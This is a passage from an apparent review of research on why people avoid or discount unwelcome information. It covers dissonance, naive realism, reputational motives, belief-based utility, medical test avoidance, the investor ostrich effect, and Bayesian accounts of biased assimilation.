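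The best-known case study behind the theory has held up less well. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her group. The book reported that when neither came, the followers kept their belief and began to look for converts. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show that the group had been looking for converts well before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group dissolved. He also found that the researchers had interfered with the group; Riecken, for example, had posed as a spiritual authority. Studies of other groups whose prophecies failed, including one of Pentecostals by Hardyck and Braden in 1962, generally did not find the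 pattern either. On Kelly's account, Martin's followers gave up their belief once they could not avoid the evidence against it. But the group was small and included undercover observers, so it is weak evidence for any theory of how people respond to contradiction.

### Choosing sources to feel better

Filip Kiil, a Danish political scientist, has tested a broader version of the idea that people avoid opposing views to feel better. In this version, people choose like-minded sources as a form of emotion regulation, meaning what people do, deliberately or not, to change their own feelings. Looking away during an upsetting film is another example. The rival explanation is that people choose like-minded sources because they expect them to be more useful.

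Kiil (2024) notes in *Looking for relief* that researchers had very rarely tested the dissonance explanation of selective exposure directly, and that the few tests had mostly gone against it. He ran two survey experiments with 4,864 American adults. The experiments supported the emotion-regulation account, as did two of three analyses of how people's existing traits related to their choices. Expected usefulness was linked to choices in those analyses, but the experiments did not support it as a cause. Kiil concludes that people do choose like-minded sources to ease negative feelings.

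Kiil got a different result when he studied how people judge facts rather than how they choose sources. *Motivated Political Reasoning* (2025) reports three surveys about immigration, with 4,186 Danish adults in all, that measured two ways of handling feelings. Emotional acceptance means noticing an unpleasant feeling and letting it be, which should make it easier to believe an unwelcome statistic. Cognitive reappraisal means thinking about a situation differently so that it feels better. Kiil reasoned that explaining away an unwelcome fact is a kind of reappraisal, so people who often reappraise should disagree more about facts along political lines.

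In the first survey, participants judged claims that Kiil attributed to politicians, such as one that non-Western immigration costs the Danish welfare state about 33 billion kroner a year. On a 100-point scale, they believed claims that suited their side 31 points more than claims that did not. The gap was the same for people high in emotional acceptance as for everyone else.

In the second survey, Kiil showed each participant only true claims that went against their view, and attributed them to the national statistics office. This time people high in acceptance did believe the unwelcome facts more, by about 12 points. Half of the participants also followed a three-and-a-half-minute recorded exercise in accepting an unpleasant sensation, while the others heard a recording that let their minds wander. The exercise raised acceptance by 6 points but had no detectable effect on belief.

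Kiil used the third survey to test whether the source of the claims explained the difference. He randomly attributed the claims to either the statistics office or politicians, and acceptance did not narrow the gap in either case. The gap was about 7 or 8 points smaller among people who habitually reappraised than among others, the opposite of what he had predicted.

The American and Danish results are compatible. People may choose what to look at by how they expect to feel, then judge a statistic mainly by whether it fits what they already believe. Kiil limits his conclusion to facts about immigration in Denmark. He adds that people may accept an unwelcome fact and comfort themselves by deciding that it is unimportant, a response he did not measure. The exercise was also a weak test, since few people would change how they handle their feelings after a few minutes of listening.

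Other researchers doubt that people reason to feel better. Lodge and Taber argue that a political idea automatically brings up the feelings a person already attaches to it, and that those feelings influence her thinking before she can manage them. Mercier and Sperber object on evolutionary grounds, because people who adopted false beliefs for comfort would have made worse decisions.

### The belief that opponents are ignorant or biased

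Naive realism is the sense that one sees the world as it is, without distortion. If the woman is sure that she has simply looked at the facts about rent control, she will expect any informed and fair-minded person to agree with her. When someone disagrees, she concludes that he must be ignorant, foolish or biased, perhaps because he owns flats, and she finds listening to him irritating and pointless. She can therefore find a challenge very unpleasant without doubting herself or feeling threatened by it.

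Naive realism predicts anger or contempt towards the other side, whereas dissonance theory predicts unease about oneself. Naive realism also predicts that people will be most averse to opposing views when they think the evidence is all on one side. Minson and Dorison judge that it has the strongest evidence of the three explanations they review, though they ask for more systematic tests.

Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found in *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents* that Americans think their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons for their positions. In a review of why disagreements turn hostile, Minson and Dorison list three causes: high stakes, the two sides' dependence on each other, and the perception that the evidence is lopsided.

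*You can't handle the truth!* (Dorison and Minson) suggests that people overrate the part threat plays in disagreement. In four studies with 1,707 people, participants consistently thought that those who disagreed with them felt more threatened than those people reported feeling. The overestimate was linked to naive realism, the assumption that one's own view is objectively right, and it made participants more confident that they could win the other person over. Someone who makes this assumption may take an opponent's resistance as a sign that he can't bear to hear the truth. Minson reports that people with such beliefs will even bet money on winning an argument, although both sides can't win. The self-reports may be too low, though, because people may not notice that they feel threatened or may not admit it.

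In Mochon and Schwartz's studies of the confrontation effect, discussed in the previous section, people's emotions also seem to match the explanation. *New article in OBHDP (October 23rd, 2024)*, a newsletter item from the journal *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes*, summarises their six studies. Information that went against people's beliefs provoked outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust directed at others, and outrage made people engage more. Outrage was stronger when the researchers framed the information as more threatening or when people thought the topic important. An unpleasant feeling can therefore lead people towards an opposing view as well as away from it, and the difference may depend on whether they can answer back. Outrage rose with threat, which suggests that anger at opponents and a sense of threat may occur together, so finding one does not rule out the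 other.

The 2009 analysis by Hart and colleagues found that more confident people avoided opposing views less. This fits poorly with naive realism, which implies that the people surest of being right should avoid opposing views most. But the analysis used a broad measure of confidence, which may have had little to do with how objective people thought they were.

Avoiding opponents' views may also reinforce the low opinion of opponents that is thought to cause the avoidance. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala linked survey answers to web browsing records and found that Americans rarely encounter the other party's news sources but are hostile to them. They argue that people judge these sources by negative and inaccurate stereotypes. A Democrat who never watches Fox News, or a Republican who never reads the *New York Times*, has few chances to find out whether it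 is as bad as she thinks, and her contempt gives her a reason to keep avoiding it.

### The effort of thinking it through

A reader needs little effort to read an article she agrees with. If she takes an opposing article seriously, she has to follow an unfamiliar argument, look for its weak points, remember what she knows on the other side and perhaps revise several related opinions. According to the effort account, she avoids the article because she would rather not do this work, even if she has no wish to protect her view.

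This account predicts that people will avoid opposing views more when they are tired or when the argument is long and difficult. It also predicts that they will avoid difficult articles that support their own side. Dissonance theory and naive realism don't make this last prediction, because a difficult article that agrees with the reader neither threatens her nor seems biased to her.

The effort account has less direct evidence than the other explanations. Frimer and colleagues found that people expected listening to the other side to take effort, but they also expected it to be frustrating. Buder and colleagues found that students were keenest to answer opponents, which is harder for the effort account to explain because writing a reply takes more work than reading. Effort may still have affected which comments they answered, since they favoured poor ones, which are easier to rebut.

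Reluctance to make an effort is also hard to tell apart from a sensible decision not to spend time on an article that would not change one's vote. To show that effort drives avoidance, researchers would need to vary how hard an opposing article is to read while keeping its content and usefulness constant, then do the same for an article that agrees with the reader.

### What other people will think

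People also rely on friends and family to confirm that they see the world correctly, and agreement helps hold many relationships together. If the woman's sister opposes rent control, hearing the case from her would reveal a difference that both might prefer to leave alone. On this account, an argument should be harder to bear from someone close than from a stranger or an unnamed source. The evidence for this is mostly about what people expect. The people Frimer and colleagues surveyed thought that hearing from opponents might damage the relationship. Reading an article carries no such risk, so this motive explains avoided conversations better than avoided reading. Epley (2025) notes that people never learn how the conversations they avoid would have gone, so a mistaken fear of falling out can last for years.

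A person may also expect trouble if she is persuaded. Someone who changes her mind about rent control may have to explain herself to her tenants' group, and she can avoid that by not reading anything that might persuade her. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review by Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), describes economic games in which an onlooker can punish players. People judge uncooperative members of their own group more harshly than uncooperative outsiders and punish them more severely, especially when they identify strongly with the group or think its reputation is at risk. However, these experiments concern selfish or disloyal behaviour, and a member who reads an opposing article has not yet broken any rule. They show why someone might fear being persuaded, but they don't show that the fear affects what people read.

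People's choice of sources can also tell others who they are. Carrying a newspaper on a train or sharing an article online suggests a political allegiance, whether or not the person has read it. *You Are What You Read* (Hart, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people dislike being seen with opposing material, apart from any dislike of reading it. In three of its four experiments, people preferred not to display material that opposed their views, even when they would not have to read it, and expected to feel more uncomfortable and less authentic if they displayed it. The other explanations don't easily account for this, because an argument people never read cannot contradict them or make them think, although they may still dislike being associated with people they consider ignorant.

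Whether such displays improve a person's reputation depends on who sees them. *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure to partisan information* (Moore, Dorison and Minson, 2023) reports five experiments with 3,598 people in the United States, with money at stake. A poster by Moore (2021) describes two experiments from the project. In one, 883 people chose political information to read. Some chose in private. Others knew that a member of their own or the opposing political group would see their choices before working with them on a task that required either good judgement or trust. In the other, 459 observers saw those choices and picked a partner for one of these two kinds of task.

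The design separates open-mindedness from loyalty, two qualities that an observer might want in a partner. A partner for a task that needs good judgement should probably look at both sides, whereas loyalty might matter more in a partner one has to trust. Moore and colleagues found that one-sided choices about what to read could improve a person's standing, but only in some conditions, depending on the kind of task, whether the observer belonged to the same group and how one-sided the choices were. The people making the choices did not anticipate that the kind of task would matter to observers, so some of them may read one-sidedly to impress people who would have preferred an open-minded partner.

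People may avoid information to protect their reputation. Good's theorem does not cover this reason, because being seen to look at the evidence can itself affect how well a person does. In an earlier version of the work, *The Role of Social Signaling in Selective Exposure to Information* (2021), Moore and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the information that leads to the best decision may not be the information that most helps a person's reputation. Someone who avoids an opposing newspaper for this reason may be acting sensibly, given what her friends are like, even though she ends up less well informed.

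Jakobsson and Stiernstedt found something similar in interviews with Swedes who publicly criticise the news media. The interviewees often gave nuanced opinions of journalism in private but rejected it outright in public. Their public distrust helped them look discerning, strengthen ties with like-minded people and influence debate. The study interviewed only outspoken critics, so it cannot show how common this is among people who keep their opinions of the news to themselves.

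In *Expressive News Preferences*, Noh (2026) tested whether people choose news differently when they imagine that others can see their choices. She asked 1,280 Americans to select headlines about gun control. Some expected to read the full articles and others did not, and some imagined that their selections would be public while others imagined that they would be private. Participants chose more headlines that agreed with their views when they did not expect to read the articles. Noh takes this as a sign that people use such choices to express an identity, and this tendency was strongest among moderate partisans. Imagining an audience made no significant difference. It should have if people mainly wanted to impress others, although an imagined audience may be too weak a substitute for a real one. Participants may instead have been expressing their identity to themselves or to the researcher.

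If people avoid opposing articles because the content threatens them or takes effort to think about, they should avoid them most when they have to read what they choose. Noh's participants were instead less one-sided in that situation. Perhaps they chose what interested them once they knew they would have to spend time on it. That would also explain why researchers find milder one-sidedness in records of what people read than in experiments where people only pick from a list.

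## Avoiding news about oneself

The woman who supports rent control could lose that argument without thinking less of herself. A poor exam mark, or a lump that may be cancer, is harder to accept, because most people want to believe that they are able, healthy and good. Psychologists call the defence of such beliefs ego protection. Because of it, news about oneself can be unwelcome even when it takes no time or money to get, and some people will pay to avoid news that can't change anything. Bénabou and Henkel (2025), in *Identity as Self-Image*, describe a 2022 study by Müller and colleagues of people who had said ten years earlier how many children they wanted. Those who had since had more children than they wanted were willing to pay to avoid being reminded of the number they had given. The wish to think oneself good also leads people to avoid finding out whom their choices harm, which a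 later section covers.

### Beliefs that feel good or bad in themselves

In Good's theorem, beliefs matter only because they guide action. To explain avoidance, economists assume that a person's well-being also depends directly on her beliefs, which they call belief-based utility.

Suppose a woman has an even chance of having a disease, and a free test would tell her for certain. Put her feelings on a scale where being sure that she is healthy counts as 10 and being sure that she is ill counts as 0. While she doesn't know, she feels 8, because she can mostly assume the best. If she takes the test, each result is equally likely, so on average she will feel

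½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

Learning therefore costs her 8 − 5 = 3 on average. Now suppose there is a treatment worth T to her if she is ill and nothing if she is healthy. She needs it half the time, so the test is worth taking if

½ × T > 3, which means T > 6.

If the treatment is worth only 4, she is better off not knowing, even though the test is free and could lead to useful care.

She is reluctant because good news would raise her feelings by 2 and bad news would lower them by 8. If uncertainty instead made her miserable, so that she felt 3 while waiting, the test would raise her average feeling by 2, and she would want it even if no treatment were available. Belief-based utility can therefore explain curiosity as well as avoidance, and it can fit almost any behavior if researchers choose the numbers after seeing what people do.

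The example makes one testable prediction: avoidance should fall when people can act on the news. A better treatment raises T and may also make illness less frightening. If being sure of illness felt like 4 and uncertainty like 8.5, learning the result would make a person feel worse by 1.5 on average, and a treatment worth more than 3 would make the test worthwhile.

A woman who is 90% likely to be ill already feels bad, so she has less comfort to lose by taking the test. One curve that fits the original three numbers is 10 × h^0.32, where h is her probability of being healthy. On that curve, a treatment must be worth about 6.7 to justify the test at a 10% risk of illness, 6 at 50% and 4.2 at 90%.

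Botond Kőszegi used this kind of reasoning in 2003 to explain why patients who suspect a serious illness put off seeing a doctor. In 2006 he applied it to ability. Someone who enjoys thinking she is clever may turn down a task that could prove her wrong. The people in these models judge the odds correctly and choose only whether to learn more.

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker (2005) instead assume that people can hold more optimistic beliefs than the evidence supports. Optimism feels good now, but people act on it and suffer for their mistakes later, so the belief that serves them best is somewhat too hopeful. In the example, an untested woman could persuade herself that she is healthy and feel 10 instead of 8. Taking the test would end that belief, so she would lose 10 − 5 = 5, and the treatment would have to be worth more than 10.

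Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2002) added that confidence can be useful. Someone who tends to give up too early will work harder if she thinks she has talent, so she has a reason to avoid feedback that might discourage her. She may also find it easier to convince an employer of her abilities if she believes in them herself.

A person who avoids news about herself, and knows that she does, would reason that she must have suspected something bad, or she would have looked. Bénabou and Henkel accept that someone this self-aware could not raise her opinion of herself on average by avoiding news. But they cite experiments in which people recalled their results in a flattering way and ended up with a higher opinion of their intelligence, which suggests that many people don't fully correct for these habits.

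### Medical tests

Huntington's disease is similar to the worked example. It is an inherited disorder of the nervous system that affects movement, thinking and mood. It usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and leads to death about 20 years later. A person with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain who will develop it. There is no cure, but the result would still help people decide whether to have children or when to retire.

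*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, uses data on 1,001 people at risk in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Investigators examined them about every nine months for up to ten years but did not tell them the findings. During the study, fewer than 10% took the test to find out their future. People with more signs of the disease were more likely to take it, as the example predicts.

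Participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the gene, and many were far too hopeful. Among untested people whose signs made the investigator at least 99% confident they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance. Hopefulness also showed in retirement decisions. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as those who knew they did not, after adjusting for differences such as age. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they did not carry it, even when their symptoms indicated at least a 90% chance of disease.

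Oster and colleagues concede that low testing rates alone would not refute the standard account, since people are also slow to sort out their pensions. They rely more on people's hopeful estimates of their own odds, and on the finding that as many as half of those at risk eventually take the test to confirm what their symptoms already show. Someone who wanted information only to make decisions would have little use for such a test. Brunnermeier and Parker's model fits the estimates better than Kőszegi's, in which people judge the odds correctly. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person who skips the test isn't making a mistake, because taking it would remove the option of believing that she is well.

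The disease complicates this reading because it impairs thinking, so some participants with clear signs may have failed to notice them rather than refused to accept them. The study also excluded anyone already tested when it began, although the results were nearly identical among the younger half of participants. Oster and colleagues published a four-page correction in 2016, so some caution is warranted about the original paper's exact figures.

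In an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff, described by Golman and colleagues, the price of a test could not explain why people avoided it. Participants were offered tests for two incurable herpes viruses, and most thought the second, which is sexually transmitted, was more serious. To avoid the result, 5% gave up $10 for the first virus and 16% for the second, and everyone who avoided the first result also avoided the second. Participants were therefore more likely to avoid the result they generally considered more serious, though most did not pay to avoid either.

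*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six sets of American survey data, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30% had refused a test, stayed away from a doctor, failed to collect a result or said they would probably avoid medical information. The table gives the average for each disease and the range within which the true average probably lies.

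| Disease | Avoided or likely to avoid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13% to 36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23% to 35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25% to 39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26% to 55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2% to 81% |

The order roughly matches the worked example's prediction. People can manage diabetes, and treatment can prolong life with cancer or HIV, whereas doctors can do much less about Huntington's and Alzheimer's. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his whole genome sequenced on condition that nobody tell him about a gene associated with Alzheimer's. The order is uncertain, though, because the intervals overlap and the Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies. The diseases also differ in other ways, such as how much they frighten people, and the studies had different kinds of participants.

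The average also includes people who stayed away for other reasons. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, but only 23% of these said they were afraid of it. If patients at other clinics had similar reasons, many of the people Offer and colleagues count would have stayed away because of forgetfulness, inconvenience or indifference, though some may have been unwilling to admit fear.

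Offer and colleagues then examined which factors correlate with avoidance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Avoidance was more common among people who expected stigma (0.36, from only three studies) and those who felt overwhelmed by information (0.26). It was less common among people who believed they could manage their health (−0.28) and those who trusted the medical system (−0.25). Anxiety had a weaker link (0.14), and gender had none.

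The link with confidence in managing one's health supports the idea that people want news they can act on. The link with overload suggests that effort matters as well as fear. Trust appeared to matter much more in Africa (−0.73) than in North America (−0.20), but the African figure seems to come from one study, because it is also the most extreme single result in the analysis.

On average, how threatened people felt had no relationship with avoidance, which doesn't fit well with a theory of ego protection, but the relationship ranged from −0.42 in one study to 0.28 in another. A threat makes bad news more painful, but it also makes a test more useful if something can be done, and in the worked example a higher risk makes the test easier to justify. The two effects may cancel out. To find out, researchers would need to vary the threat and the available treatment separately, but 87% of the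 studies were observational.

Offer and colleagues also planned to measure how avoidance affects well-being and mortality, but they found too little data. This research does not yet show how often avoiding a test leaves patients worse off.

### Investors and bank accounts

Investors can check the value of their savings at any time, and online records show when they do. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009) found that investors looked at their accounts more often in rising markets than in falling ones, and called this the ostrich effect. They proposed that looking at a gain or loss makes it feel stronger.

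In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied daily records of individual investors' online accounts in 2007 and 2008. Logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined. Investors also logged in less when they could expect larger price swings. They logged in far more often than they traded, so they can't have been logging in only to trade.

Several ordinary motives would lead investors to log in more after the market falls. Bargain hunters have most reason to check then, and so do investors who want to sell at a loss to reduce their tax bills. The best evidence that feelings matter comes from investors who held only bonds, who logged in more when the stock market was down than when it was up. If a falling market bored people or kept them busy with other things, it should have kept the bondholders away too. Golman and colleagues also note that investors were more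 likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market had risen, although trading had stopped and nothing could have changed since their first look.

The ostrich effect was stronger in men and in wealthier investors. Investors who showed it in 2007 also tended to show it in 2008, which suggests a lasting habit. But those two years included a financial crisis, and a smaller study by Gherzi and colleagues in 2014 had mixed results. Sicherman and colleagues also found that ostrich investors traded less in falling markets, so not looking may have saved some of them money by keeping them from selling in a panic.

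It is less clear that these investors were protecting their opinion of themselves. An investor may look away to stay hopeful about her retirement, to keep thinking of herself as a good judge of shares, or because losing money is unpleasant. An experiment by Gödker and colleagues, described by Bénabou and Henkel, helps to separate these reasons. Participants remembered an asset's past returns too favourably if they had chosen the asset, but not if the researchers had assigned it to them. People may therefore find bad returns harder to accept when these reflect on their own judgement.

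Bank customers behave much as investors do. Olafsson and Pagel report in *The Ostrich in Us* that people log in to their accounts more when they have more cash, less when they have more consumer debt, and more once an overdrawn account is back in credit. People also log in when their pay arrives, perhaps to pay bills or plan purchases, which would explain part of the pattern without any fear of looking. But overdrawn customers probably have more need to watch their balances than those who are comfortably off, yet they log in less.

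### Tests of intelligence

In the 1980s the German psychologist Dieter Frey gave people an intelligence test, told them invented scores and let them choose what to read about such tests. Those who received low scores preferred articles that criticised intelligence tests. Such articles could give them reasons to think that their scores meant little.

Kunda describes two studies in which medical researchers tested students for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students who were told they had it thought the deficiency less serious, and the test less accurate, than those who were told they did not.

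Neither result proves that participants were motivated by a wish to feel better, since they may already have had good reason to doubt the news. Kunda points out that students generally expect to be healthier than average, so the enzyme result could follow from what they already believed. To rule this out, researchers need to know how confident each person was beforehand and how reliable the news was.

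In an experiment that David Eil and Justin Rao reported in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), participants took an intelligence test and then estimated how likely they were to hold each rank in a group of ten. Three times, they learned whether they ranked above or below another member of the group, and revised their estimates. Their pay depended on how accurate these estimates were.

Möbius and colleagues (2022) told each participant four times whether she was in the top or bottom half, and warned that each message had a 75% chance of being right. Someone who starts out 50% sure that she is in the top half should move to 75% after a good message and to 25% after a bad one, and one of each should leave her at 50%. If she instead moves to 75% after good news but only to 35% after bad news, one of each would leave her at about 62%, so balanced feedback would make her more confident.

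In both experiments, participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. In Eil and Rao's experiment, they followed the rules of probability fairly closely after good news and were much less predictable after bad news. In Möbius and colleagues' experiment, they changed their beliefs too little after either kind, but especially after bad news. The difference disappeared in control conditions, where the messages had the same form but concerned an arbitrary ranking or a robot's performance. This rules out the explanation that people find negative messages harder to interpret. The results were similar in another part of Eil and Rao's study, in which participants rated each other's looks after speed dates.

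In Eil and Rao's experiment, participants who had come to think they ranked near the top would pay to learn their exact rank, while those who thought they ranked near the bottom wanted to be paid to learn it. People may therefore start avoiding information about their ability only after a first hint that it will be bad. Möbius and colleagues found that inflated confidence made participants more likely to enter a competition instead of taking a fixed rate for each piece of work.

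Other experiments, such as Coutts (2019), have not found that people respond more to good news than to bad. Coutts's participants knew that they would learn the truth at the end, so a flattering belief could have given them only a few minutes' pleasure. Drobner (2022) tested this explanation by varying whether participants expected to learn their true standing, and found a stronger asymmetry among those who did not. This fits belief-based utility well and suggests that people distort their beliefs most about qualities for which they will never get a definitive result.

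Other findings limit the effect further. Barron (2021) found no asymmetry when the news concerned how much money participants were likely to win, even though the hope of winning should also feel good. Bénabou and Henkel take this as a sign that people in such experiments are protecting their self-image rather than their hopes for the future. Buser and colleagues (2018) found that people who updated one-sidedly on one test did not reliably do so on two others. The tendency may depend on the task, or the measurements may be too noisy to reveal a stable trait. Thaler (2021) found that the asymmetry about ability was much stronger in men than in women, but that both sexes were equally biased about politics.

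People's desire for information may be more stable than how they update their beliefs. *Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced a questionnaire about unpleasant but useful information on health, money and personal qualities, and tested it on more than 2,400 people. Their answers were stable over time and predicted whether they would look at real information. *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information*, which reports five experiments with 2,361 people, finds that people want information about themselves more when they expect it to be favourable. But they also want information more when it seems important or when something has just raised the question, so curiosity can counteract the wish to avoid bad news.

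### Confidence and effort

If confidence makes people work harder, as Bénabou and Tirole argue, some of this avoidance could help them. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2019) had people do a tedious task on a computer and then estimate how productive they were. Overconfident participants worked harder in later rounds, and their effort fell when they received accurate feedback. Bönisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed students repeatedly and found that their belief in the benefits of studying rose by about 20% as exams approached, then dropped sharply afterwards. The actual benefits presumably did not change that quickly, so the students may have adjusted their beliefs to motivate themselves.

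In a survey described in *Motivated Beliefs in Higher Education*, 10% of students in an introductory economics course were willing to pay to avoid learning their rank on a midterm exam. Learning it made no overall difference to final grades, but students who got good news did worse than they otherwise would have, which suggests that confidence can lead people to ease off. Students who learned their rank also reported needing more hours of study to reach the grade they wanted. A student who avoids learning her rank may therefore miss information that would help her plan, even if it would not improve her grade on average.

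## Discounting a challenge that has already been seen

The woman who supports rent control cannot avoid every challenge to her view. A colleague may tell her about the study, or an opponent's leaflet may print its main finding in large type. Once she knows it, whether she keeps her belief depends on how she judges the evidence behind the finding.

### Building a case for the welcome conclusion

In Kunda's theory, a person can keep the belief she wants only as long as she can justify it. When a study challenges that belief, she may remember that it covered only two cities and forget that she has often cited smaller studies. She doesn't notice that she would have recalled different facts if she had wanted a different conclusion, so her judgment seems fair to her.

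In 1987 Kunda gave students an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, whom the disease did not threaten, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it equally convincing. If the women had doubted the article because heavy coffee drinkers know something that makes any warning about coffee sound implausible, men who drank a lot of it should have doubted the article too.

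Kunda also described evidence of limits to motivated reasoning. Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong led some students to believe that being outgoing helps people succeed, and others that being reserved does. Students then described themselves as closer to the trait they had been told was helpful. But what they already knew about themselves kept the change small, so introverts who had heard that extraversion was an advantage still rated themselves as less outgoing than extraverts did.

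The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as a difference between two questions. People ask whether they can believe a welcome claim, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. A single supporting reason is enough to accept the first, and a single objection is enough to reject the second. Most disputed subjects offer both, so people can usually get the answer they hope for without inventing anything.

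### Checking an unwelcome test result

If people apply a stricter standard to bad news, they should spend longer examining it. Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested this in 1992. Participants dipped a strip of yellow paper in their saliva to test for an invented enzyme deficiency. The paper was ordinary and never changed colour. The researchers told some participants that it would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy, so the unchanged strip indicated good health to the first group and a deficiency to the second.

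Participants decided for themselves when the test was finished. Those who got bad news took longer to decide and were more likely to test themselves again. They also thought of more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected the result, and rated the test as less accurate. In another experiment, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. They needed less information to judge an unpleasant student less intelligent than the other than to judge him more intelligent.

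Double-checking a surprising result is often sensible. Trouble comes when someone keeps checking until the answer is welcome and then stops, which psychologists call motivated stopping. Suppose a test is wrong 10% of the time, for ill and healthy people alike, and each error is independent of the last. A man repeats it only after bad news, and believes the second result. If he is ill, the chance that he ends up falsely reassured is

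0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19,

against 0.10 if he had tested once. If he is healthy, the chance of a false alarm falls from 0.10 to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. His stopping rule has nearly doubled the risk of missing an illness, although he read every strip correctly.

The second test itself did him no harm. When two equally reliable tests disagree, they cancel out, so he should return to his original estimate and perhaps take a third. His mistake was to ignore the first result and count only the second. The woman who supports rent control makes the same mistake if she searches for a criticism of the study, finds one and stops without looking for the researchers' reply.

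### Mixed evidence and political arguments

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the same method produced evidence for capital punishment for some participants and against it for others.

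Both sides thought the study supporting their view was better conducted, a pattern known as biased assimilation. Although everyone had read one study on each side, both groups also said at the end that they held their original view more strongly. This second finding is weaker because it rested on participants' own reports of how their opinions had changed, and Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that the shift largely depended on asking the question in that way.

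Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) asked students to set their feelings aside and rate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments and wrote down more thoughts about them, mostly objections. Taber and Lodge called this extra effort disconfirmation bias and argued that it drives people with opposing views further apart.

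Kiil (2023), in *Feel-good Fallacies*, repeated this part of the experiment with 2,116 American adults and varied the instructions. The first group received the original instructions, which asked them to be as objective as possible and warned that they would have to explain the debate to others. They spent about 5% longer on opposing arguments but did not list more thoughts about them. The second group only had to rate the arguments, and the third only had to read them as they would at home. Neither spent significantly longer on opposing arguments, though the third listed about 3% more thoughts about them. Opinions did not move apart in any group. Extra scrutiny may therefore be common when people expect to answer for their views, and much rarer when they glance at the news on a phone.

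A larger body of research supports the finding that people rate agreeable evidence more highly. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments with more than 18,000 participants. It included only experiments in which people judged closely matched information that either suited or challenged their politics, and left out Taber and Lodge's because the arguments on the two sides differed in content. Some of the experiments varied a study's result, as Lord and colleagues had. Others followed Cohen (2003), who told Democrats and Republicans that one party or the other supported a welfare policy. Both groups preferred the same policy when they were told their own party supported it.

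The average correlation between agreement and a favourable judgement was 0.245. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.5, somewhat larger than the 0.36 for choosing what to read, though the two figures come from different kinds of study. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) were about equally biased. In a separate survey of 951 visitors to a website, however, Democrats thought the average Republican was much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse.

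Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that the selected experiments were likely to find equal bias on both sides. Ditto, Clark and colleagues disputed this in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. Baron and Jost also questioned whether the experiments had measured bias at all.

### When doubting a contrary study is reasonable

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that rent control does not reduce the number of flats, and has no wish for this to be true. She reads a study that she thinks is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a careless one half the time. The table shows what she should believe after reading the study, according to the rules of probability.

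| | Study agrees with her | Study disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the study is careful | 62% | 26% |
| Probability that her view is right | 95% | 79% |

For example, a careful study disagrees with her with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a careless one with probability 0.5. After a disagreement, the chance that the study is careful is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. She now trusts a study that agrees with her more than twice as much as one with identical methods that disagrees, and an observer would probably call her biased. But she is reasoning like anyone who sees a new thermometer read 45 degrees on a snowy morning and concludes that it is broken.

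Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to the two standard designs. Switching a study's result to make it unwelcome also makes it less plausible to a reader with contrary beliefs. Switching the party behind a policy likewise gives new information to a voter who generally trusts her party's judgement. Either effect could lower a reader's rating, so the experiment cannot show that the reader's wishes lowered it. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* reaches a similar conclusion, that the evidence is consistent with people all wanting the truth but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

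The woman in the example is still 90% sure after reading one study on each side, because the agreeable study multiplies her odds by 7/3 and the other multiplies them by 3/7. Someone who ends up surer after reading both has probably counted her prior belief twice, once to dismiss the unwelcome study and again by treating the remaining one as new support. Lord and colleagues criticised their participants for this double counting, but did not fault them merely for being more sceptical of a surprising result.

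Even when two people's views grow further apart after they see the same evidence, this is not conclusive evidence of bias. If they hold different background beliefs, for example about how researchers choose which cities to study, the same evidence can justifiably push them in opposite directions. Kiil notes that researchers can reconcile almost any pattern of judgements with the rules of probability by assuming suitable prior beliefs, and that they disagree about how to deal with this problem.

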